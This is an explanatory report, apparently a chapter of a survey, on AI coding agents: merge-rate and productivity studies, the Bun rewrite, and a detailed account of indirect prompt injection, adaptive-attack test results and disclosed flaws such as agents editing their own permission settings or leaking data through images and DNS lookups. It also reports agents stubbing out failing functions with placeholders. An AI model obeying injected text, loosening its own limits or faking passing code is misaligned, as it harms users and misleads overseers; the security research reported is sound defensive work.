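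The type of work mattered at least as much as the tool. Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers merged 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. In the earlier data, Codex and Claude Code did better than humans on documentation, where a mistake seldom breaks the program. The tools also did different mixes of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Within a single type of work, only six of 64 comparisons between tools showed a statistically significant difference under a strict test, five of them for bug fixes. Maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's.

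The way each product opened pull requests also affected its rate. Copilot opened one before it had finished the work, so a failed attempt could stay on record as a rejection. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code worked directly with a developer and opened pull requests from that person's account. The developer could discard an unwanted result before a pull request existed. Codex could therefore have had a higher rate than Copilot even if its code was no better. The samples also differed greatly in size. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex and 459 from Claude Code in AIDev's selection of popular projects.

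A merge did not always mean that someone had examined the code. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in that selection were merged within six minutes. Some of these may have been developers approving their own agent's work. In the projects where Russo compared agents with people, owners or members had started 43.8% of the agent pull requests but had written only 27.8% of the human ones. Russo also estimated that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stayed open, after allowing for the agent, the size of the change and other known factors. A tool popular in projects that merge quickly will therefore look better than one popular in stricter projects. Merged code can also contain unnoticed bugs or security flaws.

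### More code, but not as much more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the number of work items they completed and put into use did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

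Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. If reviewers are already busy, faster coding mostly adds to the code waiting for review. The estimates average over everyone at a firm, including people who did not use the agents, so the effect on a regular user may have been larger.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools increased individual developers' coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

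### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, used agents to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, and Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that had caused it to crash. Few teams would have attempted this with the tools of the previous autumn. Rewrites on this scale had a bad reputation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (2026) describes how a nine-month estimate could grow to more than two years because the old program kept changing during the rewrite.

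Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the rewrite took 11 days. Sumner first worked out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files, then had agents translate all 1,448. Up to about 64 instances of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 ran at once. One instance wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The first complete draft did not work at all, and a later stage produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents fixed these errors, then the failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

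Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. Early on, they disrupted one another's work by running version-control commands in a shared folder. Later, some replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. The rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it.

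Bun was unusually well suited to this method because its tests made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, and because the agents could follow the existing design instead of inventing one. The new version still introduced 19 known errors that the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, the agents put a necessary operation inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of the released program.

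Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and so has an interest in the result. But the new version is in real use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the new version.

One successful rewrite cannot show how much agents help on average, even at Anthropic. METR studied that question with access to the company's internal information in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence.

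## Why could text in a file or web page take control of a coding agent?

Coding agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, and a language model cannot reliably tell that text apart from the user's instructions. If a stranger plants an instruction in a bug report or on a web page, the model may follow it, using the user's access. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The models of autumn 2025 resisted most attacks in tests that used a fixed set, but did much worse when attackers could keep revising their attempts. The models of 2026 resist these attacks better, but none is immune.

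### One stream of text

A stranger's instruction can enter the conversation the same way the error message did in the online shop example. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything the model receives ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The model cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from.

Harnesses mark where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to respect the difference. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the company used a framework called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks some sources of instructions above others, to train GPT-5-Codex to ignore injected instructions. Such training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions but does not block it from doing so, whereas a file permission can block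 a program from changing a file.

The model also cannot ignore every instruction outside the user's request, because many of them are useful. A project's documentation explains how to run the tests, and a compiler's error message often suggests a fix. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's task, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate commands from data. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Developers who confuse the two may think the worst outcome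 is an embarrassing answer. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker needs no access to the user's computer.

### How strangers' text reached an agent

| Text | Who could write it | Why the agent read it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | On a public project, almost anyone | The user asked it to fix a reported bug |
| Pull requests | On a public project, almost anyone | The user asked it to review or test a change |
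| Dependencies (packages that the project uses) | Their outside maintainers | It looked up how a package worked |
| Documentation and web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who could post there | It searched for an answer |
| Tool results | Anyone who could add to the data behind the tool | It called an MCP server or ran a command |
| Instruction files | Whoever wrote or shared the file | The harness loaded it as standing guidance |

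OpenAI's addendum warned that web search and network access exposed Codex to more untrusted text, which could now come from websites and search results as well as code. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, adds pasted bug reports and automated messages from chat services to these sources, and doubts that people could keep all of them away from an agent they wanted to use.

A coding agent can receive malicious text through a tool that is itself safe. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads into the conversation a project's README, or introductory file, with malicious instructions in it. The usual software checks, such as verifying signatures, do not catch this because the connector is working as intended.

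Instruction files are a special case because the agent is supposed to follow them. Developers often copy them from public collections, one of which had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub when Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Your AI, My Shell*. If an attacker gets text into CLAUDE.md or an agent's stored memory, the harness loads it again in every later session.

### Confused deputy, lethal trifecta and AI Kill Chain

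"Confused deputy" is an older computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Microsoft (2026) applies the term to an AI agent whose access an attacker exploits. The attacker does not have to steal a password or break into the harness. The agent already has permission to read the file or send the message, so its actions pass a permissions check.

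An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Willison advises users to avoid this combination entirely, since an agent that lacks any one of the three cannot leak data in this way.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace the Red, introduced the "AI Kill Chain" in August 2025. His *AI Kill Chain in Action* lists its steps as prompt injection, confused deputy and automatic tool invocation. Untrusted text enters the conversation, the model acts on it with the user's permissions, and the harness carries out the tool call without anyone's approval.

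The trifecta describes an agent's setup, which can be in place for months without an attack. The kill chain is a sequence of events, with the confused deputy as its middle step. The trifecta concerns only data theft, while the kill chain also covers sabotage. OpenAI's addendum lists leaked code, a backdoor in the program and deleted files as possible results of an injection, and only the leak requires a way to send data out.

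All three ideas apply to the online shop if its agent can read and answer customers' tickets through an MCP server. Suppose the workspace also contains a confidential list of supplier prices. A customer files a complaint about a wrong discount and, in the same ticket, requests the price list. A developer then asks the agent to look into the complaint.

The harness adds the ticket, including the injection, to the conversation. The model treats the customer's request as part of the job and makes two tool calls, one to open the price list and one to post it as a reply. This makes the agent a confused deputy, because it has used its own access to get the customer something they had no right to see. If the harness runs both calls without requiring approval, the kill chain is complete and the customer can read the prices.

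This agent had all three parts of the trifecta: private data (the price list), untrusted content (the ticket) and a way to send data out (the reply). The shop could have prevented the leak by storing the list elsewhere or by not letting the agent post replies. A permission prompt before the reply could also have stopped the attack at its last step, if the developer had read it. But moving the price list and removing the reply tool would not have helped if the customer had instead asked the agent to delete the discount tests.

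Rehberger later developed the idea in the conference paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), which draws on more than two dozen vulnerabilities in coding assistants and criticises vendors for relying too much on a model's output as a security control. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) use a similar name for a separate idea in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which compares multistep prompt injection attacks to malware.

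### What the tests of autumn 2025 found

OpenAI and Anthropic published test results with the models they released in September 2025. The table shows the share of attacks that failed. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results with and without classifiers, which are separate programs that try to detect and stop injections, and the table includes both.

| Model | What the model was doing | Model alone | With classifiers |
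|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Technical and business tasks with shell commands | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Email, messages and documents through MCP | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Operating a computer by clicking and typing | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5-Codex | Coding in Codex | 98% | Not given |

Of Anthropic's tests, the one with shell commands is closest to a coding agent's work. In its 500 cases, about 20 attacks got past the model, and three got past both the model and the classifier. With the classifier, the older Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well, stopping 99.2% of attacks.

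GPT-5-Codex scored 98%, the same as its predecessor, codex-1. Some of OpenAI's attacks were meant to make the model abandon its task, and others to make it do something specific later, such as give a certain final answer. The addendum does not give the number of cases. The two companies used different attacks, so these scores cannot show which model was safer.

Liu and colleagues got far worse results from finished products. They planted 314 different attacks in instruction files, asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot to do ordinary refactoring, and counted an attack as successful if the agent ran at least part of the intended command. In Cursor's automatic mode, which chose the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one of these projects they also compared products and models:

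| Product | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

These rates apply to an agent with few other protections. Liu and colleagues turned on automatic approval, so nobody could refuse a command, and they put the attacks in files that the agent was meant to follow. They ran each test only once, on product versions from mid-2025. Still, attacks on both models succeeded less often in Copilot than in Cursor, which suggests that the product around a model affects how well it resists them.

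The wording of an attack mattered too. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, Liu and colleagues found that one way of presenting the planted instructions succeeded 19 times and another never did. A model can therefore score well on a fixed set of attacks because few of them are worded in a way that works on it, while a real attacker can search for wording that does.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested two defences that work through the prompt. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When a program revised the attacks in response to the results, they succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

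Sonnet 4.5 had the same weakness. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published coding tests that used Shade, an adaptive attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. When Sonnet 4.5 used extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.7% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 70.0% of the time. Without extended thinking, the rates were 29.9% and 87.5%. Anthropic ran these tests without classifiers or other added safeguards, so a customer's product may have done better. But the results show that a September score of 96% was a poor guide to how well the model would resist a persistent attacker.

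### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Later models did much better on a single attempt, and repeated attempts still raised the risk.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shade, coding | 17.7–29.9% | 70.0–87.5% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Shade, coding | 0.3–0.7% | 10.0–17.5% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 |
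| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

If every attempt had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For Opus 4.7, p is about 0.001 and n is 100, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic measured 5 to 6%.

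Rounding alone could explain the difference. Anthropic gives the single-attempt rate as roughly 0.1%, and a true rate of 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, would give 5.8% after 100 attempts.

The scenarios also differ in difficulty, which makes the attempts less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose nine in ten scenarios are impossible to break and an attempt on the tenth works 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but 100 attempts at each scenario would break only 6.3% of them. An attacker who learns from failures would raise that figure, because later attempts would be more likely to work.

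In a coding test of Opus 5 in July 2026, differences between scenarios seem to have mattered more. Anthropic gave the Shade attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about 27 scenarios (67%), but the attacker succeeded in 13. The formula can therefore be badly wrong, so claims about persistent attackers should be based on tests with repeated attempts.

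Attack success rates also depend on what the model is doing. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. A coding agent that also controls a browser or a desktop may therefore be easier to attack than one would expect from its coding score.

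### Could training make the risk tolerable?

The best argument for relying on training is how quickly attack success rates have fallen. Opus 4.5 came out two months after Sonnet 4.5 and cut the success rate of single Shade attempts from at least 17.7% to less than 1%. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, every attack failed across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests. Anthropic has also made auto mode, in which a classifier handles most approvals instead of the user, the default for Claude Code on several plans. Willison reads this as a sign of confidence.

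Anthropic adds that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try hundreds of times. A real attacker usually does not know how the victim has set up the agent, and each failed attempt increases the chance of detection. Strict limits also make an agent less useful. OpenAI first ran Codex's cloud agent without internet access, then let users turn access on because the agent sometimes needed to install missing packages.

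Willison doubts that any detection rate short of 100% is enough. Vendors of protective software advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, but he argues that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade", because attackers can search for the remaining 5%. Attackers can also reach many targets at once. If 10,000 agents each read a page once, and the attack on it works 0.2% of the time, it will take over 20 of them on average.

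Attackers' tools are improving as well. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents at Google DeepMind searched for attacks together and shared notes. When weaker Gemini models ran the search, no attack on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, succeeded within 150 attempts. When another copy of Gemini 4 Argon ran it, attacks succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320. Attacks on the three open-weight models in the study succeeded in 99.

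These attacks asked only for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so the model could not refuse them as dangerous. The researchers had also switched off Google's defences outside the model. The results may therefore overstate the danger to customers. But a model's measured resistance can fall without any change to the model, because attackers get a better model. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on training alone.

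A limit outside the model does not depend on how persuasive an attack is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that let no secrets through, in 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it. Protecting a coding agent this way is harder, because the agent can send data out by many routes besides its reply.

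In February 2026, as part of a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code harmful instructions that looked like routine work. Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Training could hardly have prevented this direct prompt injection, because the instructions came from the user, and a model that had learned to trust its user over other text had no reason to refuse them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the attack, and that protection in the model "can't stand alone".

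Limits set outside the model have gaps too, because they have to allow whatever the task requires. An agent that may edit the code for the shop's discounts can also put a flaw in it, and restricting the agent to the workspace will not prevent that. The remaining protections are then the model's judgement and review of the change.

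## Which weaknesses were found in the products, and what did they have in common?

Two large investigations in 2025 found security flaws in every coding agent they tested. Many products had the same problems. Several let the agent edit the settings meant to restrict it, for example, and some ran commands from a project before asking whether the user trusted the project. Vendors often fixed a flaw within weeks of hearing about it, but similar flaws kept turning up in other products and sometimes in the same one.

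### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, who described the AI Kill Chain, published reports of security flaws in AI agents almost daily in a project he called the Month of AI Bugs. According to its announcement, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), the project dealt mainly with coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Devin, Jules and Amazon Q Developer (Amazon's other coding assistant besides Kiro). Every agent Rehberger reviewed had vulnerabilities, which he reported to the vendors before publishing. Some vendors released fixes within days, while others ignored the reports for months or stopped replying.

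*Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger's paper on the project, came out on 25 February 2026 and describes at least two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some allowed exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, without the user clicking anything. Others allowed remote code execution, in which an outsider runs their own code on the victim's machine. In some agents, an attacker could also plant instructions in long-term memory.

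All of these attacks could start with indirect prompt injection, but according to the paper, the products also had weak isolation and missing approval steps. In most cases, the harness allowed an action because its designers had assumed it was safe.

Many of the flaws have a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An entry usually lists the affected versions and a severity score from 0 to 10.

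### Agents that could change their own settings

Suppose the online shop's agent may edit any file in the workspace but has to ask before running a command. The second rule works only if the agent cannot edit the file that contains it. GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code had this weakness. It could change workspace files without approval, including one that could hold an experimental setting to turn off all of Copilot's permission prompts. An attacker who planted instructions in a web page or a GitHub issue could therefore make the agent turn off the prompts and then run any command on the developer's computer.

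The editor showed the user each change, with a choice to keep or undo it. But GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the editor had already saved the change to disk, and that VS Code reloads some settings as soon as they change. Edits to those settings therefore took effect before the user could undo them.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 12 August. Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot* credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzouk with finding it independently. Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem. If several people can find a flaw within a few months, attackers probably can too.

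The catalogue entry, CVE-2025-53773, lists a severity of 7.8. Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in VS Code, but MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists only Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft program, as an affected product.

During a review of Copilot's agent mode, a GitHub researcher also found that the agent could edit a settings file outside the workspace to change the command that started an MCP server. The new command ran before the user could review the edit. VS Code then stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace. In late August, GitHub was also testing a requirement for approval of changes to sensitive files, such as configuration files.

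Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph, had a similar flaw even though it kept its settings outside the project. A settings file in the user's folder is normally safer because most agents can write only to the project folder, but Amp could write to both without approval. Embrace the Red's *Amp Code* describes how an injected instruction could add commands to the list that Amp ran without asking, or add a malicious MCP server, which Amp started immediately. Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of his report.

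Amazon's Kiro had the same weakness when it came out on 15 July, and Rehberger reported it that day. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, dates the fix to 1 August, in version 0.1.42. Kiro then asked for approval before changing the settings in question, but the bulletin mentions this only for Supervised mode, not for Autopilot, Kiro's other mode. The bulletin also describes the attack as requiring access to the local system. But according to Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro*, the attacker's instructions could come from source code, an uploaded image or the result of a tool call, none of which requires access to the computer.

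Rehberger had advised AWS to consider moving sensitive settings from the workspace to the user's profile. Amp's case suggests this helps only if the agent cannot write to the new location. In July 2026, Intezer (2026) reported that a malicious entry in Kiro's MCP settings file, which is in the user's folder, could again lead to code execution despite Kiro's approval steps. Kiro reloads that file whenever it changes and starts the servers listed in it.

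### Commands and websites approved in advance

A harness that asked about every command would be tedious to use, so vendors let some commands run without a prompt. In Claude Code, these included a few network tools that look up internet addresses. The tools change nothing on the computer, but a lookup sends the name being looked up to other servers, possibly including one run by an attacker, and that name can contain data. An attacker who had planted text in Claude Code's conversation could therefore make it read a private file and send out the contents without a permission prompt.

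Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the network tools from the list. Anthropic reported the flaw fixed on 6 June, according to Embrace the Red's *Claude Code*. The flaw became public in August. Its catalogue entry, CVE-2025-55284, appeared on 16 August with a severity of 7.1. By then, Anthropic had forced users of the vulnerable versions to update, according to MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025).

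Amazon Q Developer was built on the same assumption about the same kind of tool, and could leak API keys (passwords that programs use to access online services). AWS added an approval step for these tools on 29 July. It had done the same on 17 July for several commands that search files or print text, because they could lead to code execution in Amazon Q. Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* criticizes Amazon for patching the leak without an advisory or a CVE. AWS published its bulletin on 7 October, after Rehberger's posts.

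Lists of trusted websites failed in a similar way. VS Code's agent could open pages on certain sites, including GitHub's and Microsoft's, without asking the user. The check matched the text of an address against a pattern instead of working out which site it belonged to, so an attacker could write an address that passed as trusted but led elsewhere. GitHub's researcher used this flaw, through a planted issue, to obtain a GitHub token, which is a credential for the user's account. VS Code now asks before the agent opens any address it has not seen before. Willison noted a comparable mistake in Anthropic's MCP server for working with files, which checked only the beginning of a file's path to determine whether the file was in a permitted folder.

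Even a correct check may allow too much if the approved site hosts material from many people. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) described a flaw in Claude Code's tool for reading web pages. The tool could open any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker could have Claude Code fetch files from the attacker's own page and read leaked information from the counts. Anthropic had fixed the leak through network tools a year earlier, but this flaw rested on much the same assumption, about a website instead of a command.

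### Leaks through displayed content

When a program shows an image from the internet, it automatically sends a request to the image's address, and that address can contain data. If an attacker can get a model to reply with an image whose address contains private data, the program sends out that data as soon as the reply appears on the screen. This weakness had affected chat products for more than two years before Rehberger found a new form of it in Cursor.

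Cursor could draw diagrams from text written in the Mermaid language, and those diagrams could include images from outside addresses. An attacker could use this to collect API keys or the notes Cursor had stored about its user. According to Embrace the Red's *Cursor IDE*, Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025 and Cursor resolved it on 7 July, but users didn't get the fix until version 1.3 came out on 29 July.

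The problem appears again in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), an entry that Spain's national cybersecurity institute published on 3 October. It describes a leak through images in Mermaid diagrams in almost the same words as before, this time for versions up to 1.6. Either the first fix missed a case or a later change introduced a new one.

GitHub went further in fixing a similar leak in Copilot Chat, the assistant on its website. In June 2025 a researcher at the security company Legit Security found a way to steal secrets and source code from private repositories. GitHub restricted which addresses its pages could load images from, but the attack got around this by using GitHub's own infrastructure. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat completely, so attackers no longer had an image filter to get around.

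Legit Security gives the flaw it reported a severity of 9.6, while MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) gives CVE-2025-54132, the first Cursor flaw, only 4.4. The lower score is based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult and that the attacker already has extensive privileges. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the description in the same entry, in which the attacker only has to get malicious text from a web page, an image or source code into the conversation. Severity scores are therefore a poor way to compare these products.

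### Project code that ran before the user agreed

Opening a stranger's project in a coding agent can be dangerous because its settings can start programs. Many tools therefore have a folder trust step, which asks once whether the user trusts a project before its settings take effect. Claude Code had such a step, but it read some of the project's settings before asking.

Anthropic gives the example of a developer who downloads a repository to review a pull request. A settings file in the repository defines a hook, which is a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. When the developer started Claude Code, the hook ran before the prompt to trust the folder appeared. An attacker could therefore run code with all of the developer's access, and refusing to trust the folder afterwards would not have undone the damage.

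An attacker could exploit this without involving the language model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have given no protection.

Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this type between mid-2025 and January 2026. The best documented is CVE-2025-59536. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), published on 3 October, gives it a severity of 8.7 and lists version 1.0.111 as the fix, which users with automatic updates already had.

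On 19 November, MITRE (2025) published a related entry, CVE-2025-65099, about a flaw affecting computers with a recent version of Yarn, a tool for installing JavaScript packages. Yarn can load plugins from the project folder, and Claude Code could trigger them before the user had answered the trust question. Anthropic had fixed this in version 1.0.39, well before 1.0.111, so anyone with an up-to-date copy in October was already protected.

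Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs any of the project's configuration. The company advises other developers to be as suspicious of opening a project as of a request from the internet.

OpenAI's Codex CLI had a similar weakness. A project could include a configuration file that listed MCP servers and the commands to start them, and Codex ran those commands at startup without the user's approval. Anyone who could change a repository's configuration files could therefore run commands on the computers of people who used Codex in that repository. The Hacker News reported this in December 2025 as CVE-2025-61260.

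### MCP servers that changed after approval

Cursor asked for the user's approval before it first started an MCP server from a project's configuration, then started the server whenever the project was opened. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor remembered only the server's name, so somebody could replace the command behind the name and Cursor would run the new command without asking again.

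The attacker needed more access here than in most of the other cases. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), they had to be able to change either the shared repository or files on the victim's computer. In a company, the attacker could be a dishonest colleague or an outsider who had taken over a colleague's account. They could add a harmless server, wait for the others to approve it and then change it. After that, their code would run on each colleague's computer every time Cursor opened the project, with access to any cloud credentials stored there.

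Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July without mentioning the problem in its release notes, so the researchers tested the new version. It asked for approval after any change to a server's configuration, even an added space.

Version 1.3 also fixed CVE-2025-54135, a separate flaw through which a single planted text could lead to remote code execution if Cursor read it through an MCP server. The security group AimLabs reported the flaw on 7 July, and Cursor wrote a patch the next day, according to CyberScoop. The security company Tenable says nobody had exploited either flaw before the researchers disclosed it.

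Cursor's new check covered the configuration stored in the project. It could not detect a change in a server running on somebody else's computer, because such a change leaves the configuration the same. Anthropic says of MCP in general that users can inspect a local tool and keep a fixed version of it, but the operator of a remote tool can alter it at any time after users have approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory for this reason, and recommends trying any others on fake data first.

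### Editor features that an agent could trigger

Ari Marzouk, one of the people who found the Copilot settings flaw, spent about six months examining AI code editors and the extensions that add agents to ordinary editors. He published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment), a full code editor. He reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products such as Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several of the attacks worked on every AI editor he tested.

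The attacks relied on features that editors had offered for years. One such feature checks a data file against a schema, a description of the format the file should have. The data file can give a web address for the schema, which the editor downloads automatically. A person writing the file has no reason to put private data in that address, but an agent under an attacker's influence could, and the editor's download would then send the data to the attacker. This attack worked in Cursor, Roo Code, Junie, Copilot, Kiro and Claude Code.

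Editors also let users choose which program to run for a job such as checking their code for errors. An agent that could change this setting could point it to a malicious program, and the editor would run it. In some products the agent could do the same through a workspace file, which stores the settings for a group of project folders. Microsoft published CVE-2025-64660 for this flaw in Copilot and VS Code in November 2025. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists its severity as 8.0, with an official fix available.

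These attacks worked only if the agent could edit files without asking, which the affected products allowed by default inside the workspace. Coding agents routinely edit project files and editors routinely download schemas, so neither action looks suspicious. According to Marzouk, vendors left the editor itself out of their threat models, the lists of possible attacks that guide a product's defences, and considered its features safe "because they've been there for years".

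A vendor could therefore protect every setting of its agent and still be vulnerable through the editor. This is harder to fix than a single settings file, because a mature editor has many features and extensions that react to file changes, and vendors that build on somebody else's editor did not write most of those features. Marzouk advises vendors to give agents as few permissions as possible and to run commands in a sandbox, and advises users to open only trusted projects with an AI editor. Users whose work includes reviewing code from strangers will find that difficult.

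### What was public by the end of October 2025

| What the designers assumed | What an attacker could get | Public by 31 October 2025 | Made public later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot loosen its own limits | Code execution on the user's computer | Amp (fixed in July), Kiro (fixed 1 August), Copilot (fixed 12 August) | Kiro's MCP settings (July 2026) |
| Approved commands and sites are harmless | Private files and credentials | Claude Code (fixed 6 June), Amazon Q (fixed 29 July), VS Code's web tool (fixed by late August) | Claude Code's web tool (June 2026) |
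| Displaying content is harmless | API keys and private source code | Cursor (fixed 29 July), Cursor again (3 October), Copilot Chat (October) | None listed here |
| A project does nothing until the user trusts it | Code execution when the agent starts | Claude Code (3 October) | Claude Code with Yarn (November 2025), Codex CLI (December 2025) |
| An approved MCP server stays the same | Code execution each time the project opens | Cursor (fixed 29 July) | None listed here |
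| Familiar editor features are safe | Private files and code execution | A few single cases, such as Copilot's settings | Copilot and VS Code (November 2025), IDEsaster (December 2025) |

Dates without the word "fixed" show when the flaw became public.

By the end of October, a security team that followed the news closely could have known about the first five problems and seen individual examples of the sixth, but Marzouk had not yet shown that the same editor features exposed so many products. The two flaws from 2026 may have arisen in later versions, so they are better evidence of how easily vendors repeat an assumption than of weaknesses in the October 2025 tools.

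Vendors have since fixed many of the individual flaws, but injected text can still lead to code execution. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex CLI, running with models released in 2026. The attack required only that a user ask the agent to assess an outside library's code.

### What the counts cannot show

The Month of AI Bugs and IDEsaster together report more than 50 vulnerabilities, but some appear in both. The Copilot settings flaw is one example, and AWS thanked Rehberger and Marzouk for their work on the flaws in its products.

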